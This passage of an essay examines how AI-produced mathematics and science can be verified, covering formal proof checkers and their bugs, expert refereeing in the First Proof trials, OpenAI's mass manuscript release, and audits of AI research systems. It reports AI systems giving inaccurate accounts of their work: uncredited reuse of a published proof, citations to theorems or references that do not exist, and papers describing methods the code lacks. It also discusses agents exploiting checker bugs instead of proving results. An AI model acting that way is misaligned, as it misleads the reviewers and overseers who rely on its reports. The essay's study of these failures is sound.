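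Fidelity also matters for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, that this can happen when an external force acts on the fluid. Someone who hears only that "AI solved Navier–Stokes" could easily think the proof covers a fluid with no external force. However, Charles Fefferman's official description of the Clay prize problem includes versions that allow a smooth force that dies away quickly enough. To tell whether the theorem answers one of these versions, a person has to read its formal conditions on the force.

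A later claim covers the case without a force, but its key computation was reportedly still unreleased in November, so for now the claim depends partly on something outsiders can't check. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on related equations, was more cautious. According to Computational Complexity (2026), he released three results with Lean-verified proofs and held back a fourth because its verification hadn't finished.

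Extra axioms also need human review. On 29 November, Axiom announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions. According to Root.cz, an independent check confirmed that the code compiles and relies on exactly three declared external axioms, which stand in for published theorems. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the theorem it stands in for. If an axiom is even slightly stronger than the published result, it may be false, and a false axiom can make a false theorem provable. Retrieval is useful for this comparison because the theorems are published.

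The remaining danger is a bug in the kernel itself. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that he had produced with AI assistance. It worked only because of a bug in Lean's kernel, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

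Running several kernels helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. This argument is good for accidental errors but weaker for deliberate attacks. The release notes for Lean (2026) state that the separate checker nanoda didn't have the July bug, but that Kumar had shown how a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Other Lean release notes describe a different bug that led both programs to accept the same bogus proof.

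A proof that a checker can never accept a false theorem gives better protection. *Lean4Lean* (2024), an early attempt to prove parts of Lean's kernel correct, found a bug that could let the kernel accept one. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner explains that he had only just created con-leche, a checker verified in this way, when the Riemann proof appeared. He built it partly because people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though he hasn't seen one do so without being asked. Con-leche's guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, and the guarantee was itself checked by software, so some trust in software is still needed, but much less than it would take to trust Claude's reasoning directly.

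### Does an unread proof give knowledge?

Philosophers began arguing about proofs that nobody can read long before Lean existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the problem to many cases and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check them.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what counts as a proof. Traditionally, he wrote, a mathematician can survey a proof, meaning go through it and see that it works. Nobody had done this with the computer's part of the argument. People accepted that part because they believed the machine and program were reliable. That belief was empirical, so the theorem's acceptance rested partly on something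 like an experiment.

Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. Simon proves many results, but then announces some that are too complicated for the others to follow. They accept these because "Simon says", and cite him in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was similar in form, although people have much better evidence that computers are reliable.

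The replies mostly denied that anything fundamental had changed. Paul Teller argued in 1980 that surveying is a way of finding out whether something is a proof and isn't part of what makes it one. On this view, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs, just as writing did. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that ordinary proofs already rely on empirical beliefs. Anyone who multiplies two large numbers on paper trusts their memory, eyesight and arithmetic. In 1998 Tyler Burge defended the stronger claim that people can gain a priori knowledge from a computer's proof, even though they depend on the machine.

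Teller seems right that an unreadable proof is still a proof, but Tymoczko was right about why people believe it. Confidence in Alpöge's theorem rests on facts about software and hardware. That doesn't make it weaker than confidence in a proof that people have read. Sutherland's log records that con-leche accepted 1,468,418 declarations, which are the definitions and theorems in the proof and in the parts of Mathlib it uses. If human readers checked them all, and each declaration independently had a one-in-a-million chance of still containing an error, the chance that no errors remained would be (1 − 0.000001)^1,468,418, or about 23%. Not every error would be fatal, but no human referee has an error rate anywhere near one in a million.

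People can learn that a theorem is true from a machine-checked proof they haven't read, if they have good reason to trust the checkers and have read the theorem's statement. A checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would meet both conditions. A theorem that depends on thousands of lines of unread definitions doesn't meet the second, even if every kernel accepts its proof. People then know that some formal statement is true, but not exactly which one.

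Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by explaining the proof to colleagues, finding other routes to the result and using it in their own work, rather than by checking each logical step. This also exposes mistakes. Proofs that computer programs are correct are too long and dull for anyone to treat this way, so De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected such proofs to inspire little confidence, even when a machine printed the word "VERIFIED".

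The response to Alpöge's release partly answers the worry raised by De Millo and his co-authors. Within about a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and compared the statement with Mathlib's, and others had run checkers written in different programming languages. This was a social process, but it concerned the statement and the checkers, which people can understand, unlike the proof's millions of steps. Every other proof people run through a checker is also another chance to notice a bug in it. The worry was mainly about programs, though, and it still applies to specifications that nobody discusses.

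A kernel can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't supply an understanding of why the theorem is true. William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth and came from people's desire to understand why it was true. The Riemann proof can already be useful without this understanding, because many theorems depend on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption. But according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten told Scientific American that a proof would complete the partial dictionary between branches of mathematics if it was both correct and understood.

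A formal proof at least gives people something to study. They can isolate the hard part, prove that the rest follows from it, and return to it later. The architecture project did this by having a kernel separately check the deduction from the prime estimate to the hypothesis. Anyone who understands that deduction knows why the estimate matters, even if they still have to rely on the machine for the estimate.

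### Claims with no formal statement

Machine-checked proof can't help with most claims about the world. To state in Lean that last week's compound melts at 214 °C, someone would first have to define the compound and its melting point as new objects and add axioms describing them. If one axiom gives the melting point as 214 °C, the proof takes one line and adds no evidence. Even if the axioms came from quantum mechanics and somebody managed the enormous calculation, the answer would still depend on whether the axioms described the powder in the tube. Predictions and claims about what somebody did yesterday have the same problem.

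Even with computer programs, which are much closer to mathematics, a proof covers only what its statement mentions. In October 2025, Succinct Labs and Nethermind announced that they were working to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. Someone who hears that the system is "formally verified" could easily assume that the proofs cover all of it.

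Proof is still useful for the mathematical parts of an argument that also relies on empirical claims. With retrieval alone, the earlier ten-step argument had at most a 51% chance of holding, because each of its three new steps had a 20% chance of being wrong. Suppose two of those steps are calculations and the third is a measurement. If a kernel verifies the calculations, and people confirm that their formal statements match the argument, the chance rises to 80%. The remaining 20% is the chance that the measurement is wrong, which proof cannot reduce.

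## Expert review without a reference answer

A kernel can check only arguments that someone has written in its formal language, so experts have to judge most new results. An examiner marking a student's proof can usually compare it with a correct one, but a referee reading a new result has no reference answer and must decide from the argument itself whether to believe it. Expert review can work even if nobody has published anything on the question, but it takes a lot of time from people with rare skills.

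Much of the best evidence on how well expert review works comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research questions whose solutions they have not yet published. In its second round, four AI systems attempted ten questions, and 30 mathematicians refereed the 39 attempts. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes the referees' reports, which show in detail how experts judge such work.

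### How referees judge a proof

To follow an argument, a referee has to find the difficult step. The AI systems often spelled out routine steps at length and hurried over the difficult ones. In one attempt at a question about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of linear independence), ChatGPT 5.5 Pro explained the easy material clearly but replaced the crucial step with a vague paragraph that cited several important works unrelated to the claim. A reader who judged the proof by its general level of care would have been impressed.

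Referees also try special cases. One attempt at a question about maps between four-dimensional boxes relied on two inequalities. A referee multiplied all the boxes' side lengths by c and found that this multiplied one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. Whichever side is meant to be larger, some value of c makes the inequality fail, so the referee could tell that both were false without understanding the rest of the proof.

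Experts know which mistakes are common in their field. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof about a heat equation with random disturbances, but it treated a published result that holds only almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. Dealing with the exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error. Another mistake was easier to catch. The model quoted a theorem from a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the question about boxes, and deduced the answer in a few lines. The theorem was practically the statement the model had to prove, and Guth's paper doesn't contain it. Retrieval is good at catching this kind of error.

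If a proof has a gap, the referee has to decide whether someone can repair it. First Proof used four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. A mathematical error counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without further review. This standard was hard to apply to another attempt at the matroid question, which relied on a "fact" that isn't in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, coming up with some ideas. They debated whether the attempt needed major revisions or deserved rejection, and the editors rejected it.

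These referees had more help than someone judging a truly new result. The organisers knew the answers, and another expert had already checked the human proofs. Two of the attempted proofs were of false statements, which is easy to notice when the answer is known. But an answer key is much less useful when a proof uses a different method. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved the heat equation problem in a way the problem's contributors hadn't thought of and proved a stronger intermediate result than theirs. The referees had to check that argument on its own merits, and all three rated it essentially flawless.

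On another question, the contributors had only part of the answer. They wanted to know for which probabilities p an inequality about weighted coin tosses holds, and they had proved it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their proof relied on a connection to another conjecture, which ProofCouncil missed. ProofCouncil instead proved the inequality for p = 1/k, for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The result for p = 2/k appeared to be new, and the referees passed the attempt.

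*ProofCouncil* (2026) also describes a case where nobody knew the answer. The system attempted an open problem submitted by a member of the development team, so the developers asked three outside experts to read the solution. The experts judged the result new and the argument "likely correct". They and the team member have since verified most of the proof while preparing a publication. Experts often find a proof plausible on a first reading and reach a firm verdict later, by working with it.

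### Three rounds of First Proof

First Proof's first round, in February 2026, had few rules. The organisers posted ten questions from their own research, encrypted the answers and gave anyone a week to try, but did not grade the attempts. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trials, public models including GPT 5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, and two were correct. One of those two closely resembled an existing proof, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Πέρασε η AI το πιο δύσκολο τεστ μαθηματικών*.

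Other people's attempts were very hard to vet. Scientific American describes online forums analysing purported proofs from top mathematicians and undergraduates, but nobody was responsible for reading any of them to the end. OpenAI submitted attempts by a model it was still training. After feedback from experts, it estimated that five or six were probably correct, depending on the date. One proof it had been confident in turned out to be wrong, and others were still under review, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Readers also couldn't tell how much of the mathematics people had contributed, because even a perfect referee can't learn that from the proof.

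For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each had 24 hours to answer all ten questions without human help. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names, and two or three referees read each attempt. Three of the systems were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times, breaks up the problem and checks the work.

In their published decisions, the editors passed 17 of the 39 attempts (flawless or minor revisions), asked for major revisions to three and failed 19. ProofCouncil passed on six questions, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles on five each, and a Princeton harness, whose run had technical faults, on one. Together the systems solved seven of the ten questions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven" because some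 answers were close to the pass mark. Errors on OpenAI's servers also stopped ProofCouncil from answering one question, and Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that the system would have solved it.

The third round, in October, gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil answered nine of ten questions correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, and that at least one system solved each question. A harness called MerLean solved four, and Anthropic's entry, Siege, three. The only system built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, solved none. The questions and the scoring rules changed between rounds, so ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine cannot be attributed to improved ability alone. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two sets of results for the same reason.

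Once the answers were public, grading became easier but less informative. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a later trial of another system on the third-round questions, in which a language model graded the system's results by comparing them with the published answers. The paper states that this is not a review of the proofs. If a question asks whether a statement is true, a system that guesses will match the published answer half the time.

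### Where referees can go wrong

Nobody has measured how many wrong proofs the First Proof referees accepted. OpenAI's experience in the first round shows that favourable expert feedback can be mistaken. As noted earlier, doctoral specialists missed many planted errors in their own fields, which suggests that such mistakes aren't unusual. The organisers could measure the rate by planting errors in sound proofs or by having the accepted ones formalised in Lean.

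A second referee adds little if both miss the same errors, which can happen when a page is so dense that everyone skims it. AI-written proofs often have such pages. One of the second round's "essentially flawless" proofs interleaved technical arguments and explained them so little that a referee found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Another referee said a correct proof of the same result had "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Those underpinnings help a reader notice when a step doesn't fit.

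Experts find it harder still to judge whether an idea is original. Three systems solved a question about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the question. Two of them didn't cite his paper, though they reused even its labels for points. The referees noticed because one of them was apparently Schwartz. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, whom Gazzetta.gr quotes on the first round, thinks originality is often harder to assess than correctness.

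### 722 manuscripts in one day

First Proof recruited referees before it had any proofs for them to read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts mentioned earlier, which came from an unreleased model, without first recruiting referees, and left mathematicians to decide what to read. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI published a guide of about 40 pages to help readers navigate them. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries overwhelming.

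Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with a Lean version. Lean code reduces how much reviewers have to read, but they still have to do some reading because Kevin Buzzard found that some of the code leaves out the main theorem. OpenAI described the release as raw research data and warned that the unformalised results might contain errors.

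OpenAI began correcting the 722 manuscripts the next day, withdrawing three and revising 14. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the sign error behind the withdrawals invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer accounts of which results depended on which. These 17 manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the total, but that figure can't serve as an error rate, since nobody could have read all 722 carefully in a day. The withdrawals do show that reviewers should start with the papers that others build on, because mistakes in them do more damage.

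Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. If OpenAI found the error, it could have caught it before publishing by running the audit a day earlier. If outside experts found it, public review worked quickly for at least one group of papers, but it may not work for papers few people want to read.

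Many of the papers may fall into that group. Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts expected, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model had posed them itself. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis attracted volunteer readers because the conjecture is famous, but a paper that answers a question nobody had asked has no volunteers waiting to read it. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought seven of them relevant, but only one was formally verified.

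Even experts found some of the texts hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Others were better, and Hector Pasten thought the ones he looked at credited other mathematicians well.

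Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have released the manuscripts verified in Lean first. That would have taken OpenAI little effort and helped reviewers by giving them fewer papers to start with. OpenAI says it will keep adding formal proofs and corrections and will fund workshops on the results. An advisory group of mathematicians that it consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

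Since then, people have reviewed the manuscripts piecemeal, checking the results they know or the Lean files they can run. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that its model had failed to solve. The model attempted roughly 4,000, and the number of failures affects how much reviewers should trust the successes. Suppose it had correctly solved 300 problems and OpenAI's screening let through 2% of the 3,700 failed attempts. Then 74 of the 374 published results, about one in five, would be wrong. If the screening let through 0.2%, about seven would be wrong. Reviewers can't tell which case is closer to the truth without knowing what the failed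 attempts looked like and how OpenAI rejected them.

### Screening answers before experts see them

If expert time is scarce, a model could discard the worst answers first. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, has no reference answers, so it uses language models as validators to screen candidate answers, and experts then review those that pass.

Even a mediocre validator can save experts a lot of reading, just as the weak filter described earlier saved a laboratory most of its experiments. Like that filter, it also discards some correct answers, which nobody then reviews. The experts still have to reject the wrong answers that get through, and these will probably be harder to reject than the ones the validator removed.

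To test such validators, researchers need proofs whose errors are already known. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a test from the errors that referees reported in First Proof's second round. It blocks the validators from the websites that hold the referees' reports and leaves out one system whose proofs had many errors each. It also keeps only the attempts on which the referees agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases, where experts would most like a second opinion. If a validator found an error that every referee had missed, the test would presumably count it as a false alarm.

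The harnesses in First Proof had models check their own work, including citations, with mixed results. Referees still found many missing or false citations. A separate model's opinion may also be hard to use. When the mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's papers, the response described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". The model may have found a real error or made one itself, so its response is a reason for an expert to look at the paper but weak grounds for rejecting it.

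In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) chose judges who already knew the questions well. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished AI papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both of the results they judged. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

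Such authors are unusually good judges because they know which approaches look promising but fail. They may also be too hard on a good approach that differs from their own, and two cases are too few to tell how much this matters. R&D World describes six-day runs with $3,000 budgets, possibly from the same study. The agents reviewed literature, wrote code and ran experiments capably, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' feedback. An expert can recognise a weak hypothesis by reading a paper, but someone may have to repeat the experiment to find out whether a reported result is real.

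### Is judging easier than producing?

Many plans for supervising AI systems assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. First Proof supports this if judging is compared with a human working on the problem. The 30 referees met for two days, so they spent at most 60 working days on 39 attempts, or about a day and a half per attempt, shared between two or three people. The contributors described how long it took them to find their own proofs.

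| Question | Time the contributors reported | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Definable symmetries of infinite structures | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Maps between four-dimensional boxes | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Heat equation with random disturbances | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattices built from trees | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |
| Whether a certain space is contractible | Three to four hours | 4 of 4 |

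For most of these questions, judging an attempt took far less time than finding the proof. The exception is the last one, whose contributors found a counterexample within a few hours. Judging is also easier because a single fatal error is enough to reject a proof, while whoever writes it has to get every step right. To accept a proof, however, a referee also has to check every step.

The referees spent much longer reading ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers than it had spent writing them. The model took about 39 minutes on each question for which its time is known, and all ten questions cost $117 in total. In the third round, GPT-6 Astra attempted all ten for $36, or about $5 per correct answer. Judging a proof may still require less skill than producing one, but that doesn't help a field in which machines produce proofs faster than people can read them.

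Refereeing 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 working days at First Proof's rate of a day and a half per attempt. Thirty referees could finish in about 37 days if they did nothing else. These estimates are probably too low, because First Proof limited attempts to 12 pages and its referees already knew the answers. Scientific American reports that ordinary journals take half a year or more to review a typical proof, though most of that time is presumably waiting.

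Referees also need expertise in the right field, since someone who can judge a proof about matroids may be unable to judge one about heat equations. Contributors to First Proof suggested suitable people in their own fields, but finding three referees for each question still took several rounds of invitations. One referee thought that only the few experts in operator algebras could understand an attempt at a question in that area, and that one of them would need between two days and a week to rewrite it. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, called grading an AI-generated solution "kind of a painful, thankless task". First Proof paid its referees, partly with donations from AI companies whose systems it was considering testing.

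Another way to save referees' time is to penalize systems for submitting wrong answers. In its third round, First Proof scored correctness from −1 to 1 and gave zero for no answer. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one loses L, a system with probability p of being right should submit only if its expected score, p − (1 − p)L, is above zero, which means p > L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% when L = 1 and 90% when L = 9.

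Declining questions helps referees only if a system declines the ones it would probably get wrong. Siege declined five of the ten questions, which halved the referees' reading, but only three of its five answers were correct. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right. In this small sample, the more cautious system's proofs were no more likely to be correct.

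## Experiment and replication

Even a referee who is an expert chemist can't tell from a report whether a new compound melts at 214 °C or 204 °C. Someone has to melt another sample to find out. If a second laboratory does this and publishes the reading, later checkers can compare the claim with a source that the AI system didn't write.

How much a result should raise confidence in a claim depends on how often it would appear if the claim were false. If a test is positive for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, a positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16. Odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, a 64% chance that the hypothesis is true. A second positive result from an independent test raises the odds to 256 to 9, or about 97%. The literature filter described earlier multiplied the odds by only about 2.8.

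The second test adds this much only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. A laboratory that borrows the same miscalibrated thermometer will probably get the same wrong temperature. Rerunning an analysis on the same data, which researchers often call reproduction, can reveal an error in the code but not a faulty measurement. Replication, which means collecting new data, can reveal both.

### Where experiments go wrong

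An experiment can mislead a checker if it doesn't bear on the claim, if someone misreads the result, or if the experimenters report only their successes.

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific that analyses data and searches the literature, once relied on a test that didn't bear on its claim. Given measurements from the brains of cooled mice, it found signs that cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then ruled out the possibility that the cells were making new ones. But the data showed only how much of each chemical was present at one moment. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Kosmos* that ruling out new production would require measurements over time.

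In computational research, this kind of mismatch can hide in the code. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes evaluators who noticed a paradox in an energy-efficiency result from the AI Scientist, an automated research system. They spent hours tracing code and logs to find what the system had actually optimised, which took nearly as much effort as doing the research. A correct result can also seem to support an explanation that nobody tested. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes agents that reached the right answer in physics simulations while defending a wrong mechanism.

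Even a relevant test helps only if someone interprets the results correctly. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws on four attempts at autonomous research, warns that language models tend to mistake errors for signals and overrate mediocre results. It recommends working from the raw data instead of a model's interpretation.

Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. If a laboratory tests 20 false hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of a positive result, the chance of at least one positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Someone who reads only about the positive result doesn't know to discount it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) measured how well a language model could detect when AI research systems had picked out their best test results. Given only the papers, the model detected 32% of cases and wrongly flagged 25% of the other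 papers. Given the logs and code as well, it detected 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Software proposed recipes based on the literature, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and machine-learning models identified the products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks. To identify a powder, a person or program adjusts a model of its crystal structure until the calculated pattern fits the measured one.

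*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, March 2024) concluded that none of the compounds was new. Leeman and colleagues examined all 41, plus two that the laboratory had made with human help. The original paper had classed 36 of these 43 as full successes, and they found problems with 35 of the 36. Many had more than one problem, so the numbers below overlap.

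| Problem | Compounds affected (of 36) | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 | Misread experiment |
| The paper fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Changed prediction, usually to a known compound |
| Nothing shows the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known compound has the same elements arranged differently | 24 | Misread experiment and unrecognised known compound |
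| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 | Unrecognised known compound |

The most common problem was that the predicted crystals were ordered, with each metal in its own fixed positions, while the known compounds had the metals mixed at random over the same positions. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, should have produced extra peaks if its metals were ordered, including one near 21.1°. The measured pattern lacks these peaks and fits a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years, so the result counted against the claim.

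The X-ray test couldn't have distinguished the ordered and mixed versions of a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two versions give nearly identical patterns. Chemists reported the mixed version in the 1980s.

Better analysis of the X-ray data could have corrected the poor fits. For the three compounds in the last row, a better search would have been enough. According to Leeman and colleagues, other researchers had reported these after a database snapshot was taken but before the A-Lab paper appeared.

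Nature has since published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, dated 2026. They say they meant that the materials were new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes (not the same 36 compounds as in the table) and found the other four inconclusive. The corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

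The two groups now seem to disagree mainly about how well the X-ray patterns identify the products. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the patterns from published images, while Szymanski and colleagues had the original measurements, and reviewers assessed their new analysis. These advantages favour the A-Lab team, but their standard is easier to meet because they count a mixed version of a target as a success.

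The paper on the 17-day experiments took more than two years to correct, and the correction still hasn't reached every part of the record. The copy of the corrected paper in the PubMed Central archive has a new abstract, but the short summary below it still contains the claim of 41 novel compounds. A verifier that retrieved that summary would mark a withdrawn claim as "supported".

Similar mistakes may be common. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, a January 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports that MatterGen, Microsoft's tool for predicting new materials, predicted compounds that were already in its training data. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found reported novelty checks for 38% of AI research systems, but no reports of independent evidence that any of these checks are reliable.

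### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Experiments cost money, so people usually choose what to test by judging which ideas look promising. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how well those judgements predict results. They randomly assigned 43 researchers ideas about prompting language models, 19 written by people and 24 by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers didn't know which were which. Each spent about 100 hours carrying out an idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers from 1 to 10. Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones reviewers had given the written ideas beforehand.

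| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up lower on all of them. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which shows that reviewers had overrated them. The study doesn't establish that the AI ideas were worse, because the final gap isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once.

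Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the experiments would succeed. With results, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple prompt, cost too much to run or lacked a comparison with earlier work. Researchers had replaced the human evaluations proposed in six AI ideas with cheaper automatic ones, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusion. People spent an average of 113 hours on human ideas and 94 on AI ideas. This might explain part of the difference, although reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the original ideas about equally for both groups.

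For most measures, scores before execution were only weakly related to scores afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those that had seemed more exciting even tended to turn out less exciting. Training may be one reason. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, point out that training on human feedback rewards answers that appear correct to people. If a model has learned to make ideas sound promising, reviewers can infer less from how promising an idea sounds about whether it will work. The study covered only prompting ideas from a 2024 model, so the size of the drop may not carry over to newer models or other fields. But anyone who selects AI ideas by plausibility should compare the selections with results before relying on them.

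### Audits of AI research systems

When an AI system carries out the research itself, checkers can examine its results as well as its ideas. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked experts to check them without seeing the code or papers behind them. The experts tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% for those based on the literature, and 57.9% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation.

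The last group, interpretations, is the hardest to check by other means. A checker can rerun an analysis or look up a paper, but often has no document to consult on what the new results mean together. The percentages correspond to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The company's own team also chose the reports. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos often confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. A typical discovery in its reports rests on 25 claims, so at the overall error rate about five would be wrong.

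The experts could confirm a data analysis by reproducing it, so an "accurate" analysis could still rest on bad data. Mitchener and colleagues also checked one discovery against another group's data. Kosmos had found that in certain mouse neurons, genes that help hide an "eat-me" signal from immune cells become less active with age. The other group's data showed the same pattern, though the changes were smaller. This replicates the pattern of gene activity, but showing that immune cells remove the neurons for this reason would take a different experiment.

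*When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology by comparing the genes Kosmos had picked with random ones. If random genes do just as well, Kosmos has probably found a general pattern in the data rather than a special role for the genes it picked. One gene stood out, while a 12-gene signature was modestly effective but missed the study's threshold for a discovery.

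Audits from 2026 have mainly examined whether AI-written papers match their own evidence. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 papers on computing problems, 15 from each of five systems, by rerunning the code, looking up the references and using language models to compare the described methods with the code. Four of the systems came from other developers. Among those four, the lowest share of a system's papers to pass the score check was 42%, the highest share of references that didn't exist was 21%, and the lowest share of papers whose described method matched the code was 20%. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) reports that some papers described "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" when the code contained a simple fixed rule. Even if such a paper's score is real, it is evidence about the simple rule rather than the described solver.

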